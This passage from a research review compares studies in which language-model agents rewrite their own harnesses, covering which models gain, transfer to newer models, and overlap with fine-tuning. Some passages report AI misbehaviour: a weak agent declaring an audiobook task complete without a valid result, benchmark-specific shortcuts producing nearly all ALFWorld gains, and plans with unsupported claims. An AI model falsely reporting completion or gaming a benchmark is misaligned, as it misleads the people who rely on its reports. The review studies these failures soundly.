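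| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.4 (from 66.0) | +3.6 (from 42.4) | +15.1 (from 5.8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.8 (from 73.2) | +3.2 (from 54.0) | +3.5 (from 24.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.6 (from 74.2) | +3.6 (from 61.0) | +5.8 (from 25.6) |

On SWE-bench and MCP-Atlas, mid-range models gained the most. The pattern on SkillsBench is less regular. Haiku gained 15.1 points, while Qwen3-235B, which started only about a point lower, gained 1.1.

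Benefit is also somewhat inflated by luck because it is the best of three results. Haiku's benefit on SWE-bench was 2.4 points, but its average gain was only 0.3 points, and two of the three proposers lowered its score.

To find out why the weakest model often gained so little, Lin and colleagues examined the SkillsBench runs. They recorded how often each solver loaded at least one skill, and used another model to judge whether the solver then followed it:

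| Solver | Runs that loaded a skill | Share of those that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 60% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 76% |

In one task, Qwen3-32B chose the right skill but put the request to load it inside a longer message that also contained its analysis and plan. The software accepted only a separate request, so the model never received the skill. In another task, turning essays into an audiobook, the model loaded the skill, which listed several ways to generate speech, to be tried in order. The first failed because a file was missing, and the model never tried the others. It later declared the task complete without producing a valid result.

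Weak models also drifted away from the instructions during a run. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B's adherence fell from 0.52 just after loading a skill to 0.13 at the end, while Opus's fell only from 0.89 to 0.80.

These failures don't fully explain the pattern. Qwen3-32B gained 5.8 points on SkillsBench, the same as Opus, although it didn't use most of the skills. Qwen3-235B loaded skills as often as Opus but gained much less. Lin and colleagues didn't make the same measurements on SWE-bench, where the peak in the middle is clearest.

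### One model in both roles

Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, used a single model as both agent and optimizer and let it change almost everything in the harness. The seed harness is a 49-line Python program with a short prompt, a tool for running commands, and a loop. It cannot shorten long outputs, stop a hanging command, or compact a long history.

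In each of five rounds, the agent attempts 60 new tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks:

- Terminal-Bench 2.1
- GAIA2, where the agent uses simulated phone apps while new messages arrive
- OfficeQA Pro, with questions about US Treasury documents
- τ³-Bench banking, where the agent serves a simulated customer
- SWE-Bench Pro, with problems from large software projects

The same model, running in the same harness, then reads the complete records and edits the code. It can add up to 500 lines in the first round and 100 in the last. It also writes notes for later rounds about which edits seemed to work. The system accepts the new version if it meets a few technical conditions and can complete a practice run, without comparing its score with the old version's.

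Xu tested the final harnesses on separate tasks and compared them with Codex and Claude Code, which engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic built. The changes from the seed harness, averaged over the five benchmarks, were:

| Model | Seed score | Own evolved harness (95% interval) | Engineers' harness (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.75 | +5.26 (1.4 to 9.1) | +5.13 (1.0 to 9.3) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.69 | +4.95 (1.5 to 8.6) | +3.87 (−0.4 to 8.2) |
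| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.18 | +1.93 (−2.0 to 6.0) | +1.15 (−2.6 to 4.9) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.47 | −9.23 (−13.8 to −4.8) | +8.30 (4.1 to 12.6) |

The GPT models used Codex and the GLM models used Claude Code. Sol's gain is the average of three independent searches, which gave very similar results. The other models had one search each.

In both families, the stronger model gained more from its own revisions. But there are only two comparisons, and the intervals for GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash overlap a great deal. The only large difference between a stronger and a weaker model comes from Luna's loss.

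Within two rounds, all four models had made the same basic repairs: a way to shorten long outputs, a time limit for commands, and history compaction. Every model except Luna also added a check that makes the agent confirm, before it finishes, that it has delivered the result. Sol developed this check into an independent review, in which the model starts a new conversation with only the task and the files. On one Treasury question, the model found during this review that a later bulletin had corrected a figure, and the agent changed its answer to the right one.

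The shortened outputs helped most on BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark that was not used during Sol's evolution. With the seed harness, the agent ran out of context on 65 of 100 tasks because its searches returned so much text. It answered 57 of those 65 correctly with the evolved harness. BrowseComp-Plus accounts for most of Sol's 12.5-point average gain on five new benchmarks. The average gain on the other four was 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

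Repairs like these mainly help when the seed harness makes a run crash or time out. Almost all of Sol's gain on the original benchmarks came from such runs. More than half of GLM-5.3's gain, however, came from tasks that it had previously finished with a wrong answer.

### How Luna made its harness worse

In the first round, Luna added history compaction that was guaranteed to keep only the system prompt and the task description. On GAIA2 and the banking tasks, the user's requests arrive during the run as tool call results, so the harness could delete them before the agent had carried them out.

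The agent then repeatedly inspected its surroundings until time ran out. When Luna read the records of these long runs, it concluded that the agent was wasting time on useless attempts. Over the next three rounds, it responded by further cutting the history kept after compaction, from 480,000 characters to 48,000, which made the problem worse.

In 89 of the 100 held-out GAIA2 runs, the agent saw the user's request and later deleted it. Across the five benchmarks, the share of runs that timed out rose from about 6% to 31%. Luna's score fell by 15 to 17 points on each of GAIA2, the banking tasks and SWE-Bench Pro, but stayed level on Terminal-Bench and rose by 2 points on OfficeQA Pro.

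Luna had trouble writing revisions but could use a good harness well. With Codex, it gained 8.3 points, more than twice as much as Sol. Lin and colleagues' weakest solver, by contrast, often failed to use revisions that helped other models.

Luna also wrote useful revisions when the problems were simpler. In exploratory searches on Terminal-Bench alone, with a higher reasoning setting, its held-out score rose from 51.7% to 62.1% in all three searches that had at least two rounds. The test had only 29 tasks, each run three times, so the size of this gain is uncertain. Terminal-Bench tasks also have no user whose requests can be lost from the history, so the same compaction rule would do much less damage there.

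GLM-5.3-Flash also did better when the problem was more obvious. Xu let it continue for two rounds on Claw-Eval, a benchmark that includes tasks with images and video. Nearly all of these visual tasks had timed out, and the model soon added a tool for viewing images. Its score on the visual tasks rose by 17.0 points, compared with 10.4 for Sol, although the 95% intervals overlap.

Stronger models made similar mistakes. In one search, Sol's compaction also deleted customers' requests on the banking tasks. This happened in 11 runs, and only one of them passed. In later rounds on Claw-Eval, Sol added a rule that ended a task once the agent had messaged the user. One category of GAIA2 tasks requires more work after the first message, and there the agent went from solving 8 of 20 tasks to none. These errors did less harm overall than Luna's, but Sol's edits clearly needed checking too.

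### Building a harness and then improving it

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a harder version of the proposer's job in *HarnessDev*. Six models started from a program that could parse replies and register tools but had no working loop, so it scored zero on every benchmark. Each model had to build a complete harness for tasks in coding, writing, data analysis and web research, and then run it.

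Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average, at 67.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.6, GPT-5.5 55.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro 45.2, Qwen 3.7 Max 44.0 and Seed 2.0 Pro 22.8. Harnesses built by people averaged 86.2. Opus slightly beat the human reference on writing and did better on machine-learning experiments, but it scored only 52.4% on a web-research benchmark, compared with 92.2% for the human reference. (The scores for individual models come from Daniel Vaughan's summary of the study.)

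These differences are much larger than those between Lin and colleagues' proposers, but each score also reflects how well the model performs the tasks. In another test, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran all the harnesses, and the coding score for Opus's harness fell from 69.3% to 33.0%. The harness may have suited Opus in particular, or Gemini may have been worse at the tasks.

The models then revised their own harnesses for ten rounds. The gains below, in points, are for the tasks that guided the revisions and for held-out tasks:

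| Model | Tasks seen during revision | Held-out tasks, own model | Held-out tasks, run by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +5.9 | +3.8 | −10.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +13.4 | +3.2 | −2.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +13.9 | +1.4 | −1.1 |

On the tasks that guided the revisions, the models that had built the worst harnesses gained most. On held-out tasks, the order was exactly reversed. A study could therefore conclude that either weaker or stronger models gain more from revising their harnesses, depending on which set of tasks it reported.

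These results suggest a reversal but don't establish it, because the held-out gains differ by only 3 points and the comparison covers only four models. The weaker models' own harnesses also started from lower scores, which left more obvious faults to repair. Wu and colleagues describe the gains as unstable and find that they transfer only partly to held-out tasks.

Ding and colleagues found a similar problem with tasks used in the search. With Opus 4.8 as proposer, five solvers of very different ability all reached 100% on ALFWorld. The weakest two gained 100 points and the strongest only 38, but these differences just reflect how far each solver started from a perfect score. On average, shortcuts specific to the benchmark accounted for 98% of the gains.

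### What could explain the disagreement?

The two main studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Xu measured what a model gains from its own revisions. Lin and colleagues' full results include the same measurement for three models:

| Model in both roles | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.2 | +3.4 | +4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.4 | +3.0 | +1.2 |
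| Qwen3-235B | +19.3 | −0.7 | +1.1 |

On MCP-Atlas and SkillsBench, the strongest model gained most from its own revisions and the weakest gained least, as in Xu's study. Some of these differences are only a few tasks. On SWE-bench, however, Qwen3-235B gained far more than the Claude models.

A ceiling could explain much of that exception. Opus and Sonnet already solved nearly three quarters of the SWE-bench problems with the seed harness, and OpenAI's audit found serious faults in about 16% of the benchmark. If no agent could solve the faulty problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The table below compares the solvers' benefits on SWE-bench on three scales:

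| Solver | Points gained | Increase in odds | Share of the gap to 84% closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 4.4 | 2.3 times | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.3 | 2.6 times | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.8 | 2.0 times | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 times | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 1.2 times | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.2 times | 27% |

If the highest achievable score is assumed to be 84%, Opus and Sonnet benefited about as much as the mid-strength models. This figure is only illustrative, since a model can sometimes pass a faulty problem by remembering the official solution, which leaves the true ceiling unknown. When gains are measured in odds, the weakest model gained almost as much as Qwen3-235B. The finding that mid-strength models gain most therefore depends partly on the choice of scale.

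Ceiling effects can't explain Xu's results, because all four models started between 46% and 56%. Luna had the lowest score and therefore the most room to improve.

Having the same model solve tasks and write the revisions doesn't seem to matter much by itself. In Lin and colleagues' results, solvers scored only 0.3 points higher on average with their own revisions than with those of the other six models. But in Xu's study the model also edited the harness while running in it, which Lin and colleagues didn't test. From the second round on, Luna's faulty compaction could also delete material that Luna had read to write the next revision. Luna's five editing sessions used 2.5 million input tokens in total, while Sol's used between 6.9 and 12.8 million per search. This is consistent with the faulty harness making repairs harder, though Luna may simply have read fewer records.

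A more promising explanation is how much of the harness the proposer can edit. A bad compaction rule affects every long run, whatever the solver does, while a bad skill affects only a solver that loads and follows it. Being able to edit more of the harness also gives a good proposer more ways to help.

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. Nine models each rewrote the code of a very simple harness, and the same solver then used each version on 448 held-out tasks. The gains ranged from 6.2 points when Gemma-4-31B rewrote the harness to 16.6 when GPT-5.6 Sol did. This 10.4-point spread is more than three times the largest in Lin and colleagues' study. Because the solver stayed the same, the difference must come from the revisions or from luck.

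Even so, the comparison exaggerates the effect of free editing. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which a better harness raises the score. They found these tasks using harnesses written by four models, three of which (Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2) then took the top three places. The tasks may therefore have favoured the kinds of edits these models make. Most of the top models' gains also came from search tasks, where the seed harness scored only 11.7%.

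Lin and colleagues' own results contain a weak hint in the same direction. MCP-Atlas was the only benchmark where proposers could edit prompts and memory as well as skills, and it was also where Opus was the best proposer and Sonnet came second. But the differences are small, and MCP-Atlas differs from the other benchmarks in many other ways.

Neither study tested revisions before accepting them, so the lack of a test can't by itself explain why their results disagree. It probably does explain why Luna's loss became so large. A system that compared scores could have kept the seed harness, which would have limited the loss to about zero and the gap between Luna and Sol to about 5 points instead of 14. *Self-Harness* (2026), which also uses one model in both roles, accepts edits only after testing them for such losses.

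Testing can filter out harmful edits, but the model still has to write useful ones. STOP always kept the best-scoring candidate, but GPT-3.5 made its improver worse on average, while GPT-4 made its own better. The controlled study on ARC-AGI-3 also found that some models were limited mainly by the harnesses they wrote and others by how they played.

The variety of tasks may matter as much as the freedom to edit. Luna improved its harness when the tasks came only from Terminal-Bench but damaged it when they came from five benchmarks. It had the same freedom to edit in both cases, and there was no test in either. With mixed tasks, a proposer has to predict how an edit for one kind of task will affect the others. Lin and colleagues' proposers worked on one benchmark at a time, so their study differs from Xu's in both variety and freedom, and we can't tell from the existing results how much each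 contributed.

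## Do rewritten procedures keep their value when a better model arrives?

When a better model comes out, the owner of an evolved harness can keep that harness, evolve a new one, or go back to a simple loop. The choice depends on how much of the old harness made up for weaknesses the new model no longer has.

Some people expect rewritten procedures to lose most of their value when a better model arrives. They often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in people's knowledge of a problem. A rule such as "write the output file early" looks like built-in knowledge, and a better model may write the file early without the rule. An old harness could even do harm. In *Prime Agent*, their August 2026 announcement of a coding agent, Karten,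 Zhang and Thomas argue that automatic compaction and fixed formats for tool calls suited earlier models but now force better ones to work around their own harness.

Others think a harness supplies things that weights can't. Lehmann and Vahdati name access to new tools, memory that persists between calls, and the coordination of several calls. Even a very good model can't report what this morning's test run printed unless a program puts the output in its context. But a better model may do some of this work itself. Wang and Huang cite a theoretical result by Gai and colleagues, who show that a loop of calls can compute things that a single call can't. They also show that a larger model or a longer chain of reasoning eliminates this advantage.

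Sutton's essay doesn't establish whether evolved harnesses will keep their value, because a search produces them with little human design. Lee and colleagues see their results as part of a similar pattern, in which general-purpose agents overtake hand-engineered solutions. Developers can also repeat a search for each new model. The run in *Agentic Harness Engineering* took about 32 hours, so the search method could stay useful even if every harness it produced soon became outdated.

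### Moving an evolved harness to another model

A direct test is to freeze an evolved harness and run it with a model that took no part in the search. Zhang and colleagues did this with the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent, which had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used the benchmark's 200-task subset:

| Model | Seed harness | Evolved harness | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
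| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newer version of the original model, gained about a third more from the evolved harness than its predecessor did. Its score rose from 19.0 with the seed harness to 59.5 with the evolved one, while the original model's rose from 20.0 to 50.0. The newer model therefore did better only with the evolved harness. The difference between the two gains is 10.5 points, which makes the model upgrade and the harness complements. The 95% interval on that difference is about 12 points either way if the four scores are independent, so the extra gain could be luck, but the harness clearly kept most of its value.

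That value looks smaller when the evolved agent is compared with other harnesses. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites scores from the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet solves 52.8% of the problems with mini-SWE-agent, which is little more than a loop. The Darwin Gödel Machine's seed agent was therefore a very poor match for this model, and much of the 40.5-point gain probably came from removing faults that mini-SWE-agent never had. The evolved agent leads mini-SWE-agent by only about 7 points, and this comparison is rough because the scores come from different sets of tasks.

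*Agentic Harness Engineering* (AHE) mostly tested transfer in the other direction. Its harness evolved with GPT-5.4 at the "high" reasoning setting, and the models from other families all had lower scores with the seed harness on Terminal-Bench 2:

| Model | Seed harness | Evolved harness | Gain in points | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high (used in the search) | 69.7% | 77.0% | 7.3 | 24% |
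| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 56.2% | 62.5% | 6.3 | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.7% | 61.8% | 10.1 | 21% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 36.5% | 41.6% | 5.1 | 8% |

The paper suggests that models further from a perfect score rely more on the tools and memory in the harness. The results only partly support this. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained more points than GPT-5.4, but Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the weakest model, gained the fewest. GPT-5.4 gained the most when measured by failures avoided.

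The only test on a stronger system used GPT-5.4 again, at the "xhigh" reasoning setting. The gain fell to 2.3 points, or about two tasks out of 89. It was also 2.3 points at "medium", so more reasoning alone doesn't explain the drop. The harness's step and time limits had been tuned for "high", and at "xhigh" more attempts ran out of time and counted as failures. A harness can therefore lose value because of limits that are easy to change, even when its tools are still as useful.

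Lee and colleagues tested whether a harness for olympiad mathematics transfers between models. The harness searches at least 500,000 solved problems and shows the model relevant examples. They chose it from 109 candidates by its results with GPT-OSS-20B, then ran it on 200 new problems with that model and four others. All five improved, by 4.7 points on average. Without retrieval, GPT-OSS-20B scored 47.6% and the other four scored between 23.0% and 42.6%, so the experiment shows transfer to models that were weaker at these problems. It doesn't test the paper's suggestion that future, stronger models could reuse such harnesses. Ordinary keyword search for examples improved scores by 3.4 points on average, so the search for a better harness added only 1.3 points.

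Transfer can also fail badly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Sonnet 5's harnesses, so a weak model's harness can hide most of a stronger model's ability. In *HarnessDev*, GPT-5.5's revisions helped GPT-5.5 but hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Hand-built harnesses across model generations

These transfer tests cover few upgrades from a weaker model to a stronger one, while comparisons of hand-built harnesses cover more. Those comparisons can't reveal problems specific to automatic edits, because people wrote the harnesses, but they do show whether stronger models still benefit from more elaborate software.

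Hu and colleagues compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a full-featured coding agent, using five Qwen and five DeepSeek models. On 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead shrank fairly steadily across the Qwen models, from 6.00 percentage points (18 tasks) with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 (8 tasks) with Qwen3.7-Max. Chance could explain this drop if these two models were the only evidence.

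With the DeepSeek models, the benefit of OpenCode rose and then fell instead of declining steadily. OpenCode barely helped the oldest, DeepSeek-R1, and helped the intermediate models more, but with the newest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it solved only two more tasks than mini-SWE-agent. Hu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can't use a complex harness reliably and a strong one can solve many of the tasks without it. In Lin and colleagues' tests on SWE-bench Verified, mid-strength solvers gained most from evolved harnesses, which fits this explanation.

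The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard also points to a decline. The harness OpenHands led mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. Its odds of success also fell from 1.8 times those of mini-SWE-agent to 1.3 times, so the 100% limit on scores probably doesn't fully explain the smaller lead. However, Hu and colleagues point out that developers may have trained recent models specifically for this kind of task, in which case the models would need less help with bug fixing but not necessarily with other work.

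In Starace's study of general-assistant tasks, the most capable model gained the most from the harness on the harder tasks. Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on it.

When Wang and Huang compared their own harness, Mingbird, with four others on small models, the trend depended on the measure. For each measure, they fitted a line and estimated how much the harness's advantage would change if the model were ten times larger:

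| Measure of advantage | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Best harness minus worst | +20 (−8 to +48) |
| The same, without mini-swe-agent | +1 (−30 to +26) |
| Mingbird minus goose, a rival chosen in advance | −20 (−49 to +10) |
| Mingbird minus its best rival at each size | −59 (−84 to −25) |

Only the last trend is statistically clear, and Wang and Huang attribute it to the rivals rather than to Mingbird. With the smallest model, a minimal harness called pi scored 17 out of 100 and Mingbird scored 66. With the largest, pi scored 89 and Mingbird 97. But we would expect a minimal harness to catch up as models improve if the first view is right, so the decline in Mingbird's lead shouldn't be dismissed as a quirk of the comparison. The lead does not decline, however, when measured as the share of pi's missed points that Mingbird recovered, which was 59% with the smallest model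 and 70% with the largest.

One part of Mingbird does seem to patch a weakness that larger models don't have. In one task with pi, the smallest model tried to list a folder but left out the quotation marks that the folder's path needed. It issued the listing command 274 times, all but one identical, until its context was full. Mingbird blocks repeated calls. On the same task, it disabled the failing call and later shortened the context, and the model then wrote the file. Turning off one of Mingbird's repeat-blocking rules lowered the smallest model's average score by 41 points. With the largest model, pi always produced at least one of the required files, so there were far fewer runs for such a rule to rescue. Wang and Huang didn't turn the rule off for larger models, so they didn't directly measure how much value it loses.

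Mingbird's six checks on finished work added 8 and 12 points with the two smallest models, though both gains could be due to chance. The checks added almost nothing with the two largest models.

### A simple harness on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 seems to offer the clearest case of a better model replacing a harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% in a simple harness and 100% in an elaborate one, while the newer GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in a simple one. The elaborate harnesses are "human-steered", meaning that people directed their development, even if AI wrote much of the code. They include VISTA, Retrodict and Tycho, which Lehmann, Vahdati and a colleague built.

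The scores come from different sets of games. The 25 public games are available to anyone, while ARC Prize keeps the semi-private ones for its own tests.

| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simple: keeps reasoning and compacts history | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | VISTA | Public | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Retrodict | Public | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Tycho | Public | 100% |
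| GPT-6 Astra | Minimal: carries forward only the model's notes | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simple: keeps reasoning and compacts history | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Built and twice revised by Astra | 20 public games | 92.6–97.6% |

(The 99.9% is ARC Prize's headline figure for Astra. At the highest reasoning setting, the same harness scored 98.6%.)

Other published figures for Sol are easy to misread. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* also gives it 7.8%. If the two settings tripled Sol's public score to 38.3%, that score started near 13%, so the 7.8% probably comes from the semi-private games. The same post gives GPT-5.5 0.4%, which matches its 0.43% on semi-private games in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Claude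 Opus 5, but the two scores may come from different games. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, told the outlet that different settings raise "a potential parity issue", which he accepts if companies report the settings and the cost.

The different game sets don't undermine the main comparison between Sol and Astra, because Astra also scored above 92% on most of the public games. The 100% limit is a bigger problem. Write x for Astra's unknown score in Tycho, and ignore the difference between the games. The interaction is then

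I = (x − 99.9) − (100 − 38.3) = x − 161.6

Since *x* can't exceed 100, *I* can't be higher than −61.6 points, so the model and the harness have to look like strong substitutes, whatever Tycho might do for Astra in harder games. The result shows that Astra doesn't need Tycho for these games, but not whether a similar harness would help it on games it can't already solve.

The simple harness also helped Astra a lot. Keeping the model's reasoning between calls raised its score and cut the cost of the test from $26,000 to $19,000. Astra worked out the rules of these games far better than earlier models but still needed a program to carry its reasoning from one move to the next, which supports the view that memory keeps its value as models improve.

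The model does seem to have taken over another part of the harness's job. Tycho has the agent write a program that models how the game works. ARC Prize observed Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, in its own shorthand, without a harness designed around that method. The first view predicts this kind of replacement, but observing one model's behaviour can't show how much of the score depended on that behaviour.

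Sol's 62-point gain may also overstate what Tycho's design contributed. Tycho's developers chose among four versions using the same 25 public games on which they reported scores. Tycho also made about 1,060 calls to Sol per game, so extra computation may account for part of the gain. Still, the developers chose the version using the older Claude Opus 4.8, and it then reached 100% with both Opus 5 and Sol, so a harness selected with one model can work very well with its successor.

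### Tasks that strong models still fail

A fairer test needs tasks on which the best models are far from perfect. Hu and colleagues used such tasks, from ProgramBench, in which an agent must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one, which it can run. With mini-SWE-agent, the strongest Qwen and DeepSeek models score only 43 and 45 out of 100.

On a sample of 70 of these tasks, OpenCode did not help weaker models more than stronger ones, and only the newest models used it consistently. This is the opposite of the trend on SWE-bench Pro. Results were similar on the 54 varied tasks of a third benchmark, GitTaskBench, where models began to benefit from OpenCode only above a certain level of ability. Better models can therefore need a harness less for familiar repairs but use it more for long, open-ended work.

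Hu and colleagues then added parts of a typical harness to mini-SWE-agent, first one at a time and then together, and ran the two strongest models on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. The changes from plain mini-SWE-agent, in points, were:

| Harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Sub-agents for three specific jobs, such as comparing the two programs | +5.91 | +4.46 |
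| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All the added parts | +7.37 | +6.21 |
| OpenCode | +8.80 | +7.34 |

The combined harness seems to have helped the models explore more sensibly. When Qwen3.7-Max had to recreate jq, a program for processing data files, it tried the original 133 times with mini-SWE-agent, and its version passed 25% of the tests. With the combined harness, it tried the original 43 times and passed 68%. For calcurse, a calendar program, the number of trials rose from 3 to 45 and the share of tests passed rose from 62% to 75%. The gains don't seem to come mainly from extra computation, since the combined harness used only 16% and 7% more input tokens than mini-SWE-agent.

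The loss from context compression supports Karten and colleagues' complaint about compaction. Compression cut input tokens by 54% for Qwen and 77% for DeepSeek, and Hu and colleagues think it removed requirements and debugging details the models needed later. But compaction was one of the two settings that together tripled Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. A change of model is therefore a good reason to retest each part of a harness, on the work it will do, before keeping or discarding the whole harness.

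## Does training the model add to what rewritten procedures gain?

A new model usually differs from the old one in size, training data and behavior, so it is hard to tell why a harness helps it more or less. Training an existing model further gives a cleaner comparison because the two versions differ only in the extra training. Researchers can train a model on an agent's tasks, then score the original and trained versions in both the old and new harness. With these four scores, they can measure whether the gain from the new harness depends on the training.

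Most of these experiments train an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original ones, which stay frozen. Adapters take little compute to train, and removing one restores the original model.

### What harness evolution repaired

Tian and colleagues compared the two kinds of improvement on the travel-planning tasks of DeepPlanning. The agent looks up flights, hotels, attractions and distances, then submits a plan for a trip of several days. The researchers counted a run as successful if its plan scored at least 0.5, and put every other run into one of four classes, using the first sign that applied. The table shows the share of runs in each class on the search tasks, before and after harness evolution:

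| Class | Sign in the record | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | At least half of the plan's facts match nothing the agent looked up, or it finished with known gaps | 9% → 3% | 5% → 18% |
| Harness interference | The harness itself blocked the agent | 3% → 0% | 2% → 0% |
| Loops | The agent repeated a call at least three times or used up nearly all its steps | 64% → 37% | 39% → 17% |
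| Poor plan | None of the above | 10% → 28% | 27% → 25% |
| Successful | The plan scored at least 0.5 | 14% → 32% | 27% → 41% |

The evolution loop resembled the one in *Agentic Harness Engineering*. In each round, the proposer, Kimi K3, read a summary of the failures and wrote two edits. The system ran each edited harness four times on the 48 search tasks. It rejected an edit if the average score fell by more than 0.02, if the success rate fell by 5 points, or if the rate of missing plans or of repeated calls rose by 5 points. It kept the better of the remaining edits.

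The 4B model's harness had ten accepted edits after 13 rounds. The 9B model's harness had three after five rounds, and all three changed a file of written lessons. The proposer also wrote tools for the 9B model, but the agent didn't use most of them. Removing the lessons from the finished 4B harness lowered its held-out score by 0.120, and removing three new tools lowered it by 0.090. Most of the rules that blocked or forced actions made little difference.

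Tian and colleagues conclude that developers should use harness evolution to repair faults in how the agent works, and training to repair poor plans. This conclusion follows partly from how they classified runs. A run that loops counts as a loop even if its plan would have been poor anyway, and repairing the loop in such a run only moves it to the "poor plan" class. The proposer also never saw how often plans had failed each scoring check, though supplying those totals in a later search with Gemma 4 12B still produced no clear gain.

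### Why delivery and quality are complements

The DeepPlanning score is r × q, the share of plans delivered times their average quality. Suppose one improvement raises *r* by Δr and another raises *q* by Δq. Together they give

(r + Δr)(q + Δq) = rq + qΔr + rΔq + ΔrΔq

The last term is the interaction. It is positive when delivery and plan quality both improve, because delivering more plans raises the score more when the plans are better. Raising delivery from 55% to 90% adds 0.105 to the score if the plans average 0.30, and 0.158 if they average 0.45. With the small model MiniCPM5-2B, evolution raised delivery from 61% to 71%, but the delivered plans scored only about 0.16, and the overall score rose by 0.004.

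If a harness raised only delivery and training raised only quality, their gains would therefore multiply exactly. But both could raise delivery. Each could then add only missing plans that the other hadn't already recovered, and delivery can't exceed 100%.

### Old and new weights in both harnesses

For training data, Tian and colleagues ran each model in its evolved harness on the search tasks and kept up to three of the best runs per task. This gave 82 runs for the 4B model and 98 for the 9B model. They trained two adapters for each model. One changed only the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the context. The larger one also changed the layers thought to hold most of a model's factual knowledge. The attention-only adapter did better on the search tasks with the 4B model, and the larger one did better with the 9B model. With these adapters, the scores on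 the 72 held-out tasks were:

| | 4B, attention-only adapter | 9B, larger adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither improvement | 0.164 | 0.323 |
| Evolved harness only | 0.297 | 0.442 |
| Training only | 0.290 | 0.454 |
| Both | 0.379 | 0.449 |
| Prediction if the gains add | 0.423 | 0.573 |
| Interaction | −0.044 | −0.124 |

Tian and colleagues treat a difference between two scores as noise if it is below 0.035, or below 0.05 if one score averages only two runs, as the 4B model's harness-only score does. The margin for an interaction is wider, roughly 0.05 for both models. The harness-only scores also come from a different night, and an unchanged agent's score could drift by up to 0.05 between nights. The 4B model's shortfall of 0.044 is therefore too small to show whether its gains add or partly overlap. The 9B model's shortfall is too large for these errors to explain, and either improvement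 alone did about as well as both, which suggests that the two improvements substitute for each other. Multiplying the gains would have predicted 0.525 and 0.621, far above the actual scores.

For the 4B model, the gains from the evolved harness and from training overlapped mainly in the delivery rate. Delivery rose from 55% to 90% with the harness, to 78% with training and to 97% with both, whereas the two gains added together would have given an impossible 113%. Quality, which is the score divided by the delivery rate, reached 0.39 with both, close to the 0.40 expected from adding the gains. The 9B model already delivered 97% of its plans, so there was little left to improve except quality, which each change raised from 0.33 to between 0.45 and 0.48. In the seed harness, training reduced the share of held-out runs with poor plans from 28% to 5%. In the evolved harness, it reduced that share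 from 19% to 6%, but runs with unsupported claims replaced them.

Some overlap between the gains from training and from the harness was likely, because the adapters learned from runs in the evolved harness. This makes the experiment a good test of whether training can absorb a harness's gain. It is weaker evidence about training on unrelated data, which might fix different faults.

To check that the content of those runs mattered, the researchers trained a placebo adapter on the 9B model with the same inputs and settings, but shuffled the model's replies so that each input was paired with a reply to a different one. The placebo lowered the held-out score from 0.379 to 0.152, while the real adapter scored 0.426 on the same night. Extra training alone therefore didn't produce the gain. But training on mismatched replies would probably do harm, so the test doesn't identify which parts of the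 real replies helped.

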